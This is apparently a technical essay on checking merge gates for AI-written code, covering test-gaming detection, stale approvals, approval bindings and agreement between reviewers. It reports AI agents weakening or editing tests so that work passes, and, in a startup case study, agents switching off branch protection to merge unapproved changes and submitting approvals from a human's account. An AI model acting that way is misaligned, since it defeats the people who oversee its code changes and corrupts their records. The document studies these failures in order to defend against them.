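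In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that broad rules can produce many false alarms. They used such rules to search 2,499 runs of their own coding agent for suspicious commands, patches and test edits. The rules flagged 546 runs, but an AI judge confirmed gaming in only 31 of them (5.7%). The judge saw the issue, the agent's patch, the official fix, the suspicious actions and a list of the test files that the scoring system would overwrite. No person checked its verdicts, and the search can't measure how much gaming the rules missed.

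When an agent edited a test, the judge had to decide whether the official fix would produce the new expected result. In one SymPy task, an old test expected an error when a program asked for the minimum of no numbers. The official fix removed that error, so an agent was right to rewrite the test to expect a value instead. If the official fix would fail the new test, the agent may have weakened the test, or it may have made an honest mistake and written a test to match it. Kim and colleagues counted about five cases near the boundary between the two. A merge gate has no official fix, so its judge has to compare the new expected result with the specification.

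Project histories can supply justified test edits. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 314 commits from 10 Java projects in which developers changed the code and its tests together. In 172 of them, the code change made existing tests fail and the developers rewrote those tests. In 207, which overlap with the first group, they rewrote tests that still passed but did not properly check the new behaviour. An evaluator could use these commits as honest cases after confirming that the requirements justified each edit. The gamed cases should come from the same projects, or a detector might succeed by recognising the project.

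The discount function shows how to score four basic cases. The visible tests all use a price of 1, and one of them expects an order of 100 units to cost 90. A held-out test, kept up to date with the requirements, uses an order of 100 units at a price of 2.

| Case | What the agent does | Test edited? | Held-out test | Gamed? | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified edit | The shop raises the threshold to 200 units. The agent updates `DISCOUNT_FROM` and changes the expected total from 90 to 100. | Yes | Passes | No | Accept |
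| Unjustified edit | The threshold stays at 100 units. The agent writes `>` and changes the expected total from 90 to 100. | Yes | Fails | Yes | Reject |
| Honest failure | The agent takes 0.1 off for each unit instead of 10% off the total, and leaves the tests alone. | No | Fails | No | Reject |
| Honest success | The agent writes `>=` and leaves the tests alone. | No | Passes | No | Accept |

Held-out tests alone would wrongly flag the honest failure, and edit detection alone would wrongly flag the justified edit. Requiring both methods to flag a change gives the right answer in all four cases, but it would miss an agent that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests without editing a test, or one that weakens a test but submits correct code, as Gemini did in EvilGenie. A full sample needs these two cases as well.

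The evaluator should report four rates: the share of gamed changes that the detector flags, and its false alarm rates on justified edits, honest failures and honest successes. Each group must be large enough to give a useful estimate. If a detector flags five of 100 justified edits, its actual false alarm rate on such edits could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

The justified and unjustified edits in the table change the same line of the same test from 90 to 100. A detector that reads only the test file has to classify both edits the same way, so pairs like this show whether a detector uses the specification.

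## When the code changes after approval

Even if a verifier reaches the right verdict, wrong code can still get in if somebody edits the project afterwards. A verdict applies to one revision, which is a complete snapshot of the project's files. Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, gives each snapshot its own identifier, so a gate can check whether a revision is the one the reviewer saw. But a busy project changes many times a day, and few reviewers would accept a new review request after every edit. Each gate therefore needs a rule for which edits require a new approval, and an evaluator can measure how often that rule is wrong.

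### Three ways an approval goes stale

The simplest case is a new commit added to the change after approval. A reviewer approves the discount function with `>=`, the agent then pushes a small clean-up that accidentally changes it to `>`, and the change is merged under the earlier approval. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could do this on purpose just before a merge.

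An edit to another file can also change what approved code does, as when a new threshold in `settings.py` changes what the approved `pricing.py` charges. Deployments are especially vulnerable because the file that people approve is often a short list of commands, while the scripts and settings those commands load determine what happens.

Two correct changes can also conflict once both are in the main code. Suppose one pull request moves the discount out of `order_total` and into the checkout page. Another pull request, written the same week, adds a quote page that relies on `order_total` to apply the discount. They edit different files, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and each passes its own tests. After both are merged, a customer ordering 100 units at a price of 1 is quoted 100 but pays 90 at checkout. Neither reviewer approved the combined code, which didn't exist when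 they reviewed the changes.

### What the platforms check

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that cancels approvals when the diff (the added and removed lines the reviewer saw) changes. GitHub stores the diff at the moment of approval, and if a later push alters it, nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves it again. Approvals by Copilot, GitHub's own reviewer, also lapse on new commits. Projects have to turn the setting on, and by default administrators can bypass it and the branch's other rules.

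A milder setting requires only that someone other than the person who made the latest push has approved it. Older approvals stay in force, so when a complex change needs many reviewers, only one of them has to look again. GitHub recommends cancelling stale approvals instead if a team worries about people slipping unreviewed code into an approved pull request.

*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes two gaps that GitHub closed with these rules. Previously, a developer could build a merge locally, add unreviewed edits to it and push the result to a protected branch. GitHub also added together approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a branch could receive code from a pull request that lacked the required approvals.

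GitLab removes approvals by default when someone adds changes to a merge request. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, it compares an identifier calculated from the old diff with one from the new diff, so rebasing a change (replaying the same edits on top of a newer main branch) doesn't always remove the approvals. A project can instead remove approvals only from code owners (the people responsible for particular files) whose files a new commit touches. This requires fewer repeat approvals, but an approval can remain when an edit to another file affects the approved code. For example, if one person owns `pricing.py` and another owns `settings.py`, a new commit that raises the threshold in `settings.py` removes only the second person's approval, even though it changes what the function in `pricing.py` does.

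Gerrit, another review platform, records a reviewer's vote separately from the test result. By default, it keeps the vote after a clean rebase if the diff, the lines around it and the commit message stay the same. It keeps the test result only if the underlying code is also unchanged, so the tests must run again after a rebase onto newer code. This division is sensible because the reviewer judged an edit, while the tests ran a whole program. Gerrit would keep the reviewer's approval of the quote page after the discount had moved, so catching the conflict would depend on the tests.

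Somebody still has to run those tests on the combined code. GitHub lets a project require that a branch include the latest main code before it merges, but on a busy project the main code may have moved again by the time the tests finish. A merge queue automates the work:

1. A pull request joins the queue once it has its approvals and has passed its checks.
2. The queue combines it with the latest main code and with every pull request ahead of it.
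3. A server runs the required checks on that combination.
4. The pull request merges only if they pass.

Uber's *Bypassing large diffs in SubmitQueue* describes a similar system that handles thousands of commits a day. According to a secondary account, *Monorepo tooling*, Uber's main branch passed its checks only 52% of the time before the company introduced the system, even though the individual changes had passed. But a queue catches only the conflicts that a test exposes. If the quote page's tests use an order of 50 units, the combined code passes, and nobody asks the reviewers to look again.

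### Two errors to count

A gate can be wrong about an old approval in two directions. It can go on accepting an approval after something that approval depended on has changed, or it can demand a new one when nothing relevant has:

- stale acceptance rate = relevant edits after which the gate still accepts the old approval ÷ all relevant edits
- needless request rate = irrelevant edits after which the gate demands a new approval ÷ all irrelevant edits

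GitLab's public issue tracker has examples of both. In *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve*, a user showed that the merge button stayed available for a few seconds after a new commit, while the old approval was still on the page. *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* is a complaint that authors had to collect approvals again after a rebase or an update from the main branch, even when the proposed change worked exactly as before.

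Neither rate means much alone, as with false acceptances and false alarms. The evaluator also has to work out what each approval depended on to decide what counts as relevant.

### How much an approval should cover

An approval's binding records which files or which revision the approval covers, so it determines which edits a gate can detect. The binding usually contains a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The gate recalculates the digest before the run, and any edit to the file changes the result.

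Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined bindings for deployments, releases and commands that agents run. The run's configuration names certain files in the project for it to read, directly or through other files, and Hossen calls these the authority set. It contains the approved file and, for instance, the scripts that file calls and the settings those scripts load. Two properties describe how well a binding fits this set:

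- A binding is sound if it covers every file in the authority set. When a tool loads everything in a directory, the binding has to cover the directory itself, so that a newly added file also ends the approval.
- A binding is exact if it is sound and covers nothing else.

For the discount function, a binding to `pricing.py` alone is unsound because it doesn't cover the threshold in `settings.py`. A binding to both files is sound and exact. A binding to the whole commit is sound but not exact, because correcting a typo in the shop's help page would end the approval.

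Hossen then measured how much the choice matters in 20 public projects. For each project, Hossen picked a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and traced by hand which other files it led to. The resulting sets ranged from two to 44 files. Hossen checked up to 500 commits per project, 5,251 in all, for edits to the approved file or anything else in the set. Of the 542 commits that edited a file in the set, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. These commits came from ordinary development, with no attacker involved.

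The same counts give both error rates for four kinds of binding, if every edit to a file in the set is relevant and every other commit is irrelevant:

| What the approval covers | New approvals requested | Stale acceptances | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 of 542 | 0 of 4,709 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 of 542 | 0 of 4,709 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 of 542 | 0 of 4,709 |
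| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 of 542 | 4,709 of 4,709 |

The authority set's perfect score is true by definition, because the same hand-made lists were used to define which edits were relevant. The set also counts every edit to a listed file as relevant, even a corrected comment, so some of the 542 requests would feel needless to a reviewer. If a slightly oversized set triggered new requests after 10% of the irrelevant commits, it would add about 471 needless requests to the 542 justified ones.

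Teams don't always need an authority set. If a run can use the exact commit that somebody approved, binding the approval to that commit is sound for any task and requires no investigation. But a standing approval, such as permission for an agent to repeat a deployment command for several weeks, has to remain valid after unrelated edits. Hossen notes that standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code match a command's text and don't cover the contents of any file, as in the top row of the table.

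The 54.6% is uncertain and doesn't describe projects in general. Hossen searched for projects in which the approved file relies on other files, and dropped seven cases because the set was too hard to complete. One project supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share is 43.6%. Allowing for the small number of projects, Hossen puts the plausible range at 36% to 71%. The share depended on the kind of file. For workflows that deploy to a particular environment, 145 of 184 relevant commits were missed. For programs that generate other workflow files, only one of 24 was missed, because developers nearly always changed the program and its output together.

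Two demonstrations on copies of these projects show how much a missed edit could matter. In one, the approved file was a program that decides how much review a change needs, using thresholds from a separate settings file. Hossen changed one line of the settings, lowering the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the program alone accepted the edit, while a check on both files rejected it. In the other, the approved workflow was also unchanged, but an edit to a file that the deployment loads gave a cloud account permission to write to a storage area it could previously only read.

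### Agents name different files each time

Someone has to list the files, and the obvious candidate is the agent, which has already read the project and often writes the description that a person approves. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex, running GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each tried four tasks eight times. Three of the tasks relied on several files and the fourth on only one. When the record had room for a set of files, 62 usable runs gave these results:

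- The agent calculated the digest correctly in 61 runs.
- The set included every file that Hossen had listed in 59 runs.
- The set matched Hossen's list exactly in 24 runs. In most of the others, the agent had added extra files.

Sixteen of the 38 runs that didn't match differ because of one debatable choice about which files to list. For a task using Helm, a tool that installs software from a directory of templates, both agents listed all 62 files in the directory every time, while Hossen's list had 43. Helm loads that directory, so counting these runs as exact is defensible and would raise the number of exact matches to 40.

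A more serious problem appeared with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files. Sixteen runs with the same task, prompt and files produced five different sets of files. Codex got the set right all eight times, but Claude Code produced four different sets in eight runs. Two of these contained five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files that determine what the deployment creates. A gate that used either record would accept any edit to the Terraform configuration. Nothing in the record would reveal the omission, because the digest was correct for the files it covered. The one miscalculated digest was less dangerous, because a gate that recalculated it would reject the run and repeat the request.

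Hossen also tried a record with room for only one file and let the agents write that one file wasn't enough. They did so in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that needed only one, so their statements barely distinguished the two kinds of task. An evaluator therefore has to include single-file tasks and repeat each task, because good results in one set of runs are weak evidence of how the next set will go.

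Hossen recommends that the gate calculate the digest itself and get the set of files from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs or a list that people maintain in the project. The gate could also cover whole directories and accept some needless requests. But in two of the three tasks that relied on several files, one file lay outside the directories that held the others, so a directory rule would have missed it unless someone named it separately.

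### Receipts that name a version

A binding can also limit what people may do with an approval. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a system at MewDesign, the company behind an AI design product, that stores each approval as a receipt. The receipt names the approver, the permitted action, the work item and environment, the exact version, the scope and the time. The gate accepts it only if:

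- the approver is on the list of trusted people;
- the work item, environment and version match the current ones;
- the action falls within the scope;
- nobody has used the receipt before, and it hasn't expired.

An approval for the test environment doesn't permit a release to users. A new commit makes the receipt invalid, even if the pull request and its title stay the same. A passing test result from the old version can't be used to support the new one either.

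In July 2026, five pull requests in this system reached the stage where a person had to approve an exact version for testing. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. In one case that Pang and colleagues describe, a review led to a new commit after the earlier version had passed its tests in the test environment, and the system cancelled the old approval and evidence. Someone created a replacement pull request two minutes later, but its automated checks still referred to an earlier state of the branch it would merge into. The reviewing agent stopped and didn't reuse the passing results.

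That is one episode at one company, reported by the people who built the system, so it shows that such a gate can work but gives no error rate. It also suggests that a strict gate can reject valid approvals. An earlier reply contained the required approval phrase and some extra words, and the system ignored it. The exact phrase arrived two hours later, so the first reply may well have been a valid approval. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the code can still change in the moment between the check and the action.

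### Recomputing a gate from its records

A team can check afterwards whether its gate worked, because GitHub records the revision and time of each approval and test run. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) ran this check for Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is technical lead. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects customers' data, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. Its three-person engineering team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, most of them associated with Claude Code agents.

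For each merged pull request, the procedure is:

1. Take the pull request's last commit before the merge.
2. Look for an approval that names this commit, comes from an account other than the author's and was in place before the merge. Ignore it if GitHub has dismissed it or the same reviewer later gave a different verdict.
3. Find every run of the required test on this commit that started before the merge, and take the latest. It must have finished successfully before the merge.
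4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

The whole check took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it on a schedule. Because it doesn't rely on GitHub having enforced the rules, it can find merges people made while the rules were off. However, it examines the last commit on the branch, not the combined code that ends up on main, so it could miss a conflict like the one with the quote page if the branch wasn't up to date.

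Manji left out the merges made by a bot that updates outside software packages, and found:

| Period | Merges | Merges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

Most of the failures in the first period predate the company's review rule. Administrators could merge without approval, and 264 merges had no prior approval from a second account. For another 22, someone had approved an earlier revision.

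In the second period, the rule applied but agents kept switching it off. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, scripts removed the protection before individual merges and restored it afterwards. Fourteen of the period's 18 failed merges received approval later, and the other four never did.

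Four of the 18 also lacked a passing test. The required test had failed on three, and on the fourth it hadn't started before the merge. The merge script had read the pull request's combined status instead of the required test's result on the latest commit, and the company's log recorded all four as passing. The script now reads the required test's result on the latest commit.

The six failures after 3 October came from a single command. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below it, and an engineer had approved all eight. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting at the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when the agent came to merge that one, its approval was for an older revision. Tests on the six new revisions started between 8 and 11 minutes after the merges.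 Nothing stopped the agent because the company had protected only its main and production branches.

No stale approval reached the main code this way. When the combined change arrived at the protected branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the test passed before the merge. The stack shows why a team should report results for each branch separately and say which branches the rule is meant to cover.

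Cancelled approvals were common even when the gate worked. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. In 51, someone rewrote the branch's history, for example by rebasing it, and in the other 26 someone added new commits. The counts don't show how many of the resulting requests for re-approval were needless, but one engineer said the effort of re-approving an unchanged diff was "close to zero". If a gate often requires such re-approvals, many of its valid approvals willPROVIDE little evidence that anyone reviewed the code again.

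### Approvals that an agent submitted

All 263 merges into main after 3 October had a valid approval from a second account. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from Manji's account, and saved logs of the agents' commands show that an agent submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried signs of another agent's work, although GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work.

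Manji made some of the decisions in those 71 cases and had an agent pass them on. Manji left the others entirely to agents, but kept no record of which were which. The other 192 merges aren't a clean comparison group, because one engineer also used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked their findings before approving.

An approval can identify the right revision without showing who judged it, which affects both audits and measurement. If an evaluator uses approvals from people's accounts as human reference labels, some of those approvals may have come from an AI, and the evaluator would then be scoring one AI reviewer against another.

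Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and letting only people change the protection rules. The same login had let agents approve changes and suspend the rule that governed those approvals. The company hadn't tried these measures by the end of the study. Manji also proposes that reviewers state conditions by requesting changes, because GitHub counts a conditional approval like any other. An engineer had approved two pull requests "with one precondition", and both merged without it being met.

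The study covers one small company, and its author directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. The rule stayed on for only two weeks. But anyone with access to a project's records can repeat the main procedure, and its results don't depend on the author's memory.

### Reopening a review comment

A single objection can come back after someone has dealt with it. GitHub can block a merge until people have marked every review comment as resolved, but that mark records a decision about the comment and doesn't guarantee that the fault has gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, presents a procedure called REVAL that ties each resolution to a revision and checks it again when necessary:

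1. Write a few small tests from the review comment.
2. Run them, and record the text of each function and constant that the run used.
3. When a new revision arrives, compare the recorded text with the current text. If nothing has changed, keep the earlier result.
4. If something has changed, run the tests again. Reopen the concern if any of them fails.

If the tests can't run, perhaps because someone has renamed the function, REVAL marks the concern as undetermined and tries again at every revision.

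In Alenezi's running example, a reviewer notices that a function for reading quantities accepts "-3", though it should accept only values above zero. The table compares the true state of the fault with three ways of deciding whether someone has fixed it. One marks the concern resolved as soon as the line the reviewer commented on changes, and never reopens it. The other two run tests, one using only the reviewer's example and the other adding the inputs "0" and "7".

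| Revision | What the developer does | Fault | Line has changed | Reviewer's example | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reformats the line | Present | Resolved | Open | Open |
| 2 | Rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | Present | Resolved | Resolved | Open |
| 3 | Moves the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Fixed | Resolved | Resolved | Resolved |
| 4 | Edits the helper, which accepts zero again | Present | Resolved | Resolved | Open |

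At revision 4, the function the reviewer commented on hasn't changed. REVAL still reruns the tests because it recorded at revision 3 that they used the helper.

Alenezi tested the approach on 441 artificial concerns, built from 12 kinds of fault in small Python programs. Each concern went through a short series of edits, giving 1,284 revisions to assess. Alenezi determined the concern's true state at each revision using a hidden set of six or seven tests per fault.

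| Method | Remaining faults marked resolved | Recurrences detected | Tests run per concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commented line has changed | 72.9% | 5% | 0 |
| REVAL with the reviewer's example only | 37% | 45% | 1.91 |
| Three tests, stopping after the first success | 30% | 0% | 3.51 |
| Three tests at every revision | 11% | 80.4% | 8.73 |
| REVAL with three tests | 11% | 80.4% | 5.73 |

REVAL reached the same decision as running the tests at every revision in all 6,420 comparisons, with 34% fewer test executions. Its errors therefore came from tests that missed part of the fault, not from stale results. With five tests per concern, REVAL marked only 2.6% of the faults that were still present as resolved and detected 97% of recurrences.

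A version of REVAL that tracked functions but ignored constants missed every fault that came back through a changed constant. It would leave an approval of `order_total` in place after `DISCOUNT_FROM` changed. Even the full version assumes that the tests give the same result each time and depend only on code it can track. For anything that relies on the clock, the network or outside files, Alenezi recommends falling back on broader or more frequent checks.

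The three tests used for these results came from the hidden set that also decided the true state, which gave the method an advantage. In a second experiment, one AI agent wrote three tests from each comment and the original code, and another independently wrote the tests for scoring. REVAL did about as well, marking 13% of the remaining faults as resolved and detecting 88.3% of recurrences. But both agents used the same family of models, so they may have overlooked the same things. The new scoring tests disagreed with the original ones on 92 of the 1,284 assessments, mostly where the comment was ambiguous. One comment left it unclear whether an email address whose domain ends in a dot is valid.

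REVAL needed fewer test executions in this experiment but took 3.3 times as long as running every test again, because the tests finished in microseconds and tracking the code took longer than running them. Alenezi estimates that REVAL would save time once a test takes more than about 0.42 milliseconds. Many real tests are far slower than that, but the study didn't measure any of those.

Artificial histories can show how each method fails, but not how often those failures happen in real projects. Alenezi decided how many cosmetic edits, partial repairs and recurrences to include, and built the partial repairs to pass the reviewer's example. The 72.9% depends heavily on that mix, and falls to about 61% without the 194 cases in which the latest edit was only cosmetic. The rule about changed lines is also a deliberately simple stand-in, not GitHub's own method, so the figure doesn't measure how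 many GitHub comments people have wrongly marked as resolved.

Alenezi has published a plan for a study of about 300 concerns from at least 15 real projects, with two people labelling each revision independently. Alenezi also specifies which results would count against the approach. For example, if faults rarely return after a correct repair, there is little reason to keep checking for them.

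## When reviewers disagree

Two people who label the same revision independently, as Alenezi plans, will sometimes disagree, and experienced reviewers often do. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, and an expert overruled some of the AI verdicts on Erata and colleagues' fidelity probes. When three experts labelled AI review comments for Pereira and colleagues, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. An evaluator who needs one reference label per change must decide how to handle these disagreements, as must a team whose gate relies on several reviewers.

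### Why two reviewers give opposite verdicts

Suppose the issue says "10% off orders over 100 units", the patch uses `>`, and one reviewer accepts it while another rejects it. The rejection may come from an AI model that would have accepted the patch on another run. Or the reviewer who accepted it may not have read the contracts, which promise the discount starting at 100 units. If there are no contracts, the two may interpret "over 100" differently. Or they may agree that customers who order exactly 100 units will pay too much, but disagree on whether such a rare case should delay a release.

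| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same reviewer changes its verdict on the same input | Repeating the review |
| Missed fact | One reviewer cites an input, file or requirement that the other didn't consider | Running the code, or showing both the evidence |
| Ambiguous requirement | They agree on what the code does but not on what it should do | Asking whoever owns the specification |
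| Different standards | They agree that there is a fault but not that it should block the change | A written rule on what blocks a merge |

An evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone why reviewers disagree, so each reviewer should record a reason. Reasons can also reveal disagreement between reviewers who gave the same verdict. For example, two reviewers might both reject a patch, one because it charges the wrong price and the other because a variable is badly named.

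### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. Here, reviewers A and B each accept 90 of the same 100 patches:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 patches. But two people who each accepted 90% of the patches at random, without reading any, would agree on about 82: they would both accept 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject one (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

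κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the reviewers accept patches. If each had accepted only 50 patches and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappas from two projects are therefore hard to compare unless the projects accept similar shares of changes.

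Some statisticians consider 0.11 far too low for reviewers who agree on 84% of cases. Gwet's AC1 uses a different idea of chance. It assumes that reviewers guess only on some of the cases, and that a guess is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject". If *q* is their average acceptance rate, AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 36% when *q* is 0.9. Guesses agree half the time, so chance agreement is 18%:

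AC1 = (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.80

The same 100 patches thus show agreement "barely better than chance" by kappa and "high agreement" by AC1. For a merge gate, the low kappa is the more useful warning. Of the 18 patches that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only two, and one would be expected by chance. A's rejection of a patch is therefore weak evidence that B would reject it too. AC1 is high mainly because both reviewers accept most patches. However, so few rejections make kappa imprecise, and its true value here could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

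An evaluator should publish the whole table so that readers can calculate any of these measures. The evaluator should also give kappa and AC1 side by side, as Shen and colleagues did when two AI models classified their reviewers' findings. Reporting agreement on each verdict separately also helps. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of joint rejections divided by the sum of the two reviewers' rejection counts (2 × 2 ÷ 20 = 20%). The same calculation for acceptances gives 91%.

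Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha work on the same principle for three or more reviewers. None of these measures shows whether the reviewers are right, since reviewers who make the same mistake also agree.

### What divided the raters of 115 patches

Reviewers often disagree about patches because they disagree about what a fix must do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written fixes at Google for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. In a preliminary test, three of the authors each wrote their own rubric, or list of requirements, for five bugs and used it to judge 52 patches. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31.

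The raters then judged the same patches with a rubric that another rater had written. Each rater's two sets of verdicts agreed at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, so people contradicted themselves about as much as they contradicted each other. When two raters used the same rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. Three new raters using improved shared rubrics reached 0.66. The sample was only five bugs, but the results suggest that evaluators should agree on the requirements before asking anyone for verdicts.

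The main study covered 115 patches for 48 bugs, all of which had passed the test that exposed the bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from its description and the official fix, and people corrected the draft. They had to change 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting needless requirements. Three of the authors then judged each patch independently. They were unanimous on 81 patches and split on 34, and Shi and colleagues sorted the splits by reason:

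| Reason for the split | Patches | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 | Missed fact |
| The patch made unnecessary changes | 9 | Different standards |
| The rubric was unclear, incomplete or contradictory | 8 | Ambiguous requirement |
| Raters disagreed on whether the code was correct | 2 | Usually a missed fact |

Only two of the 34 disagreements were directly about whether the code worked. The largest group came from oversights, which a rater can correct on a second look. The raters reached a consensus on all 34 by discussing them.

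Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the patches, using the same rubrics. Measured against the consensus, it wrongly rejected only three of the 44 valid patches, but it accepted 22 of the 71 invalid ones. Fourteen of those 22 were patches that had divided the people. The published counts allow a comparison of its false acceptance rates:

| Patches | Invalid by consensus | Accepted by the AI judge | False acceptance rate |
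|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Raters split | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| All | 71 | 22 | 31% |

An evaluator who drops disputed cases would measure 17% instead of 31%. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but the sample would exclude many of the cases that are hardest for the verifier. It is better to keep the disputed cases, label them as carefully as possible, and report the results with and without them.

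The corrected rubrics helped the AI judge too. Its agreement with the consensus (kappa) was 0.57 with the corrected rubrics, 0.38 with the uncorrected drafts, and 0.39 with the official fix but no rubric.

A working patch could be labeled "invalid" in this study, because the published example of a rubric requires the developer to initialize a variable in a particular way and in a particular file. The study also covers only patches from one company for one kind of bug.

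### Repeating the same review

Nobody in that study judged a patch twice with the same rubric, so the reviewers may have overlooked some of the requirements through lapses they wouldn't repeat. This is easy to check with AI reviewers, because the evaluator can repeat an identical review and count how often the verdict changes.

AI reviewers vary widely in how often they repeat their own verdicts. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Claude Opus 5.5's reviews at high effort, and none of the verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. In *VeeReview* (2026), an older open model, Qwen3 32B, scored each pull request three times and gave the same complete verdict every time for only 33% of them. Each verdict had four parts, which makes an exact match harder. If the parts varied independently, each would have stayed the same across all three runs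 for about 76% of the pull requests. Qwen3 32B also failed a calibration check that the study had set in advance.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each through a security pipeline with four Claude models. On average, 81% of runs matched the prompt's most common verdict, but only about eight of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. Some of this variation may come from differences in the generated code rather than in how the pipeline judged it.

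Turning off a model's deliberate randomness doesn't make its verdicts fully repeatable. A server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. *VeeReview* notes that the resulting rounding differences can alter the output. In a long review, one changed word early on may lead the model to open a different file and reach a different verdict.

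An average can also hide which cases vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models repeatedly choose the better of two answers on 29 general tasks. About 14% of the choices would change on a repeat, but the changes were concentrated in some of the tasks. Many tasks never changed, while a few were split almost evenly between the two answers. The average would be about the same if every task had a 92% chance of getting its usual answer each time. The evaluator should therefore list the changes by case, because the unstable cases need another kind of check.

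A reviewer's consistency also depends on the type of task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B repeated its preference between two code repairs in roughly nine out of ten comparisons, but did so less often when comparing tests. Qwen-2.5-coder, also small, repeated its preferences about tests only 50% of the time. These models are far weaker than current reviewers, so the figures are mainly a reason for a team to measure how consistent its own reviewers are.

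Running the same reviewer three times and taking the majority reduces random variation, but it doesn't necessarily reduce error, because it makes the reviewer's usual answer more likely even when that answer is wrong. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong patch, the majority of three runs accepts it 22% of the time. If that chance is 70%, the majority accepts it 78% of the time.

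### Combining three reviewers

Using different reviewers can help more, provided that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of wrong changes and rejects 10% of correct ones, like the verifier in the first example. If their errors are independent, a gate that rejects a change when any reviewer objects would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of wrong changes. But its false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27.1%, because a correct change would pass only if all three reviewers accepted it.

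If three reviewers each miss 40% of wrong changes and flag 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 35.2% of wrong changes (3 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> × 0.6 + 0.4<sup>3</sup>) and flags 2.8% of correct ones (3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup>). Compared with a single reviewer, the vote removes most of the false alarms but few of the misses, because each reviewer is right about 90% of the correct changes and only 60% of the wrong ones.

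These results change if some wrong changes fool everyone. Suppose 30% of them fool all three reviewers, perhaps because the mistake is in the issue itself. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, so each misses one in seven of the rest:

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, 30% fool everyone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Reject on any objection | 6.4% | 30.2% | 27.1% |
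| Reject on a majority | 35.2% | 33.9% | 2.8% |
| Reject only if all three object | 78.4% | 55.9% | 0.1% |

Rejecting a change when any reviewer objects has little to recommend it if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose 150 of 1,000 changes are wrong. A single reviewer accepts 60 wrong changes and rejects 85 correct ones. Three reviewers together accept 45 wrong changes and reject 230 correct ones, assuming their errors on correct changes are still independent. The team therefore handles 145 more false alarms to catch 15 more faults. If the reviewers' errors on wrong changes were also independent, the three would catch 50 more faults than a single reviewer, with the same 145 extra false alarms.

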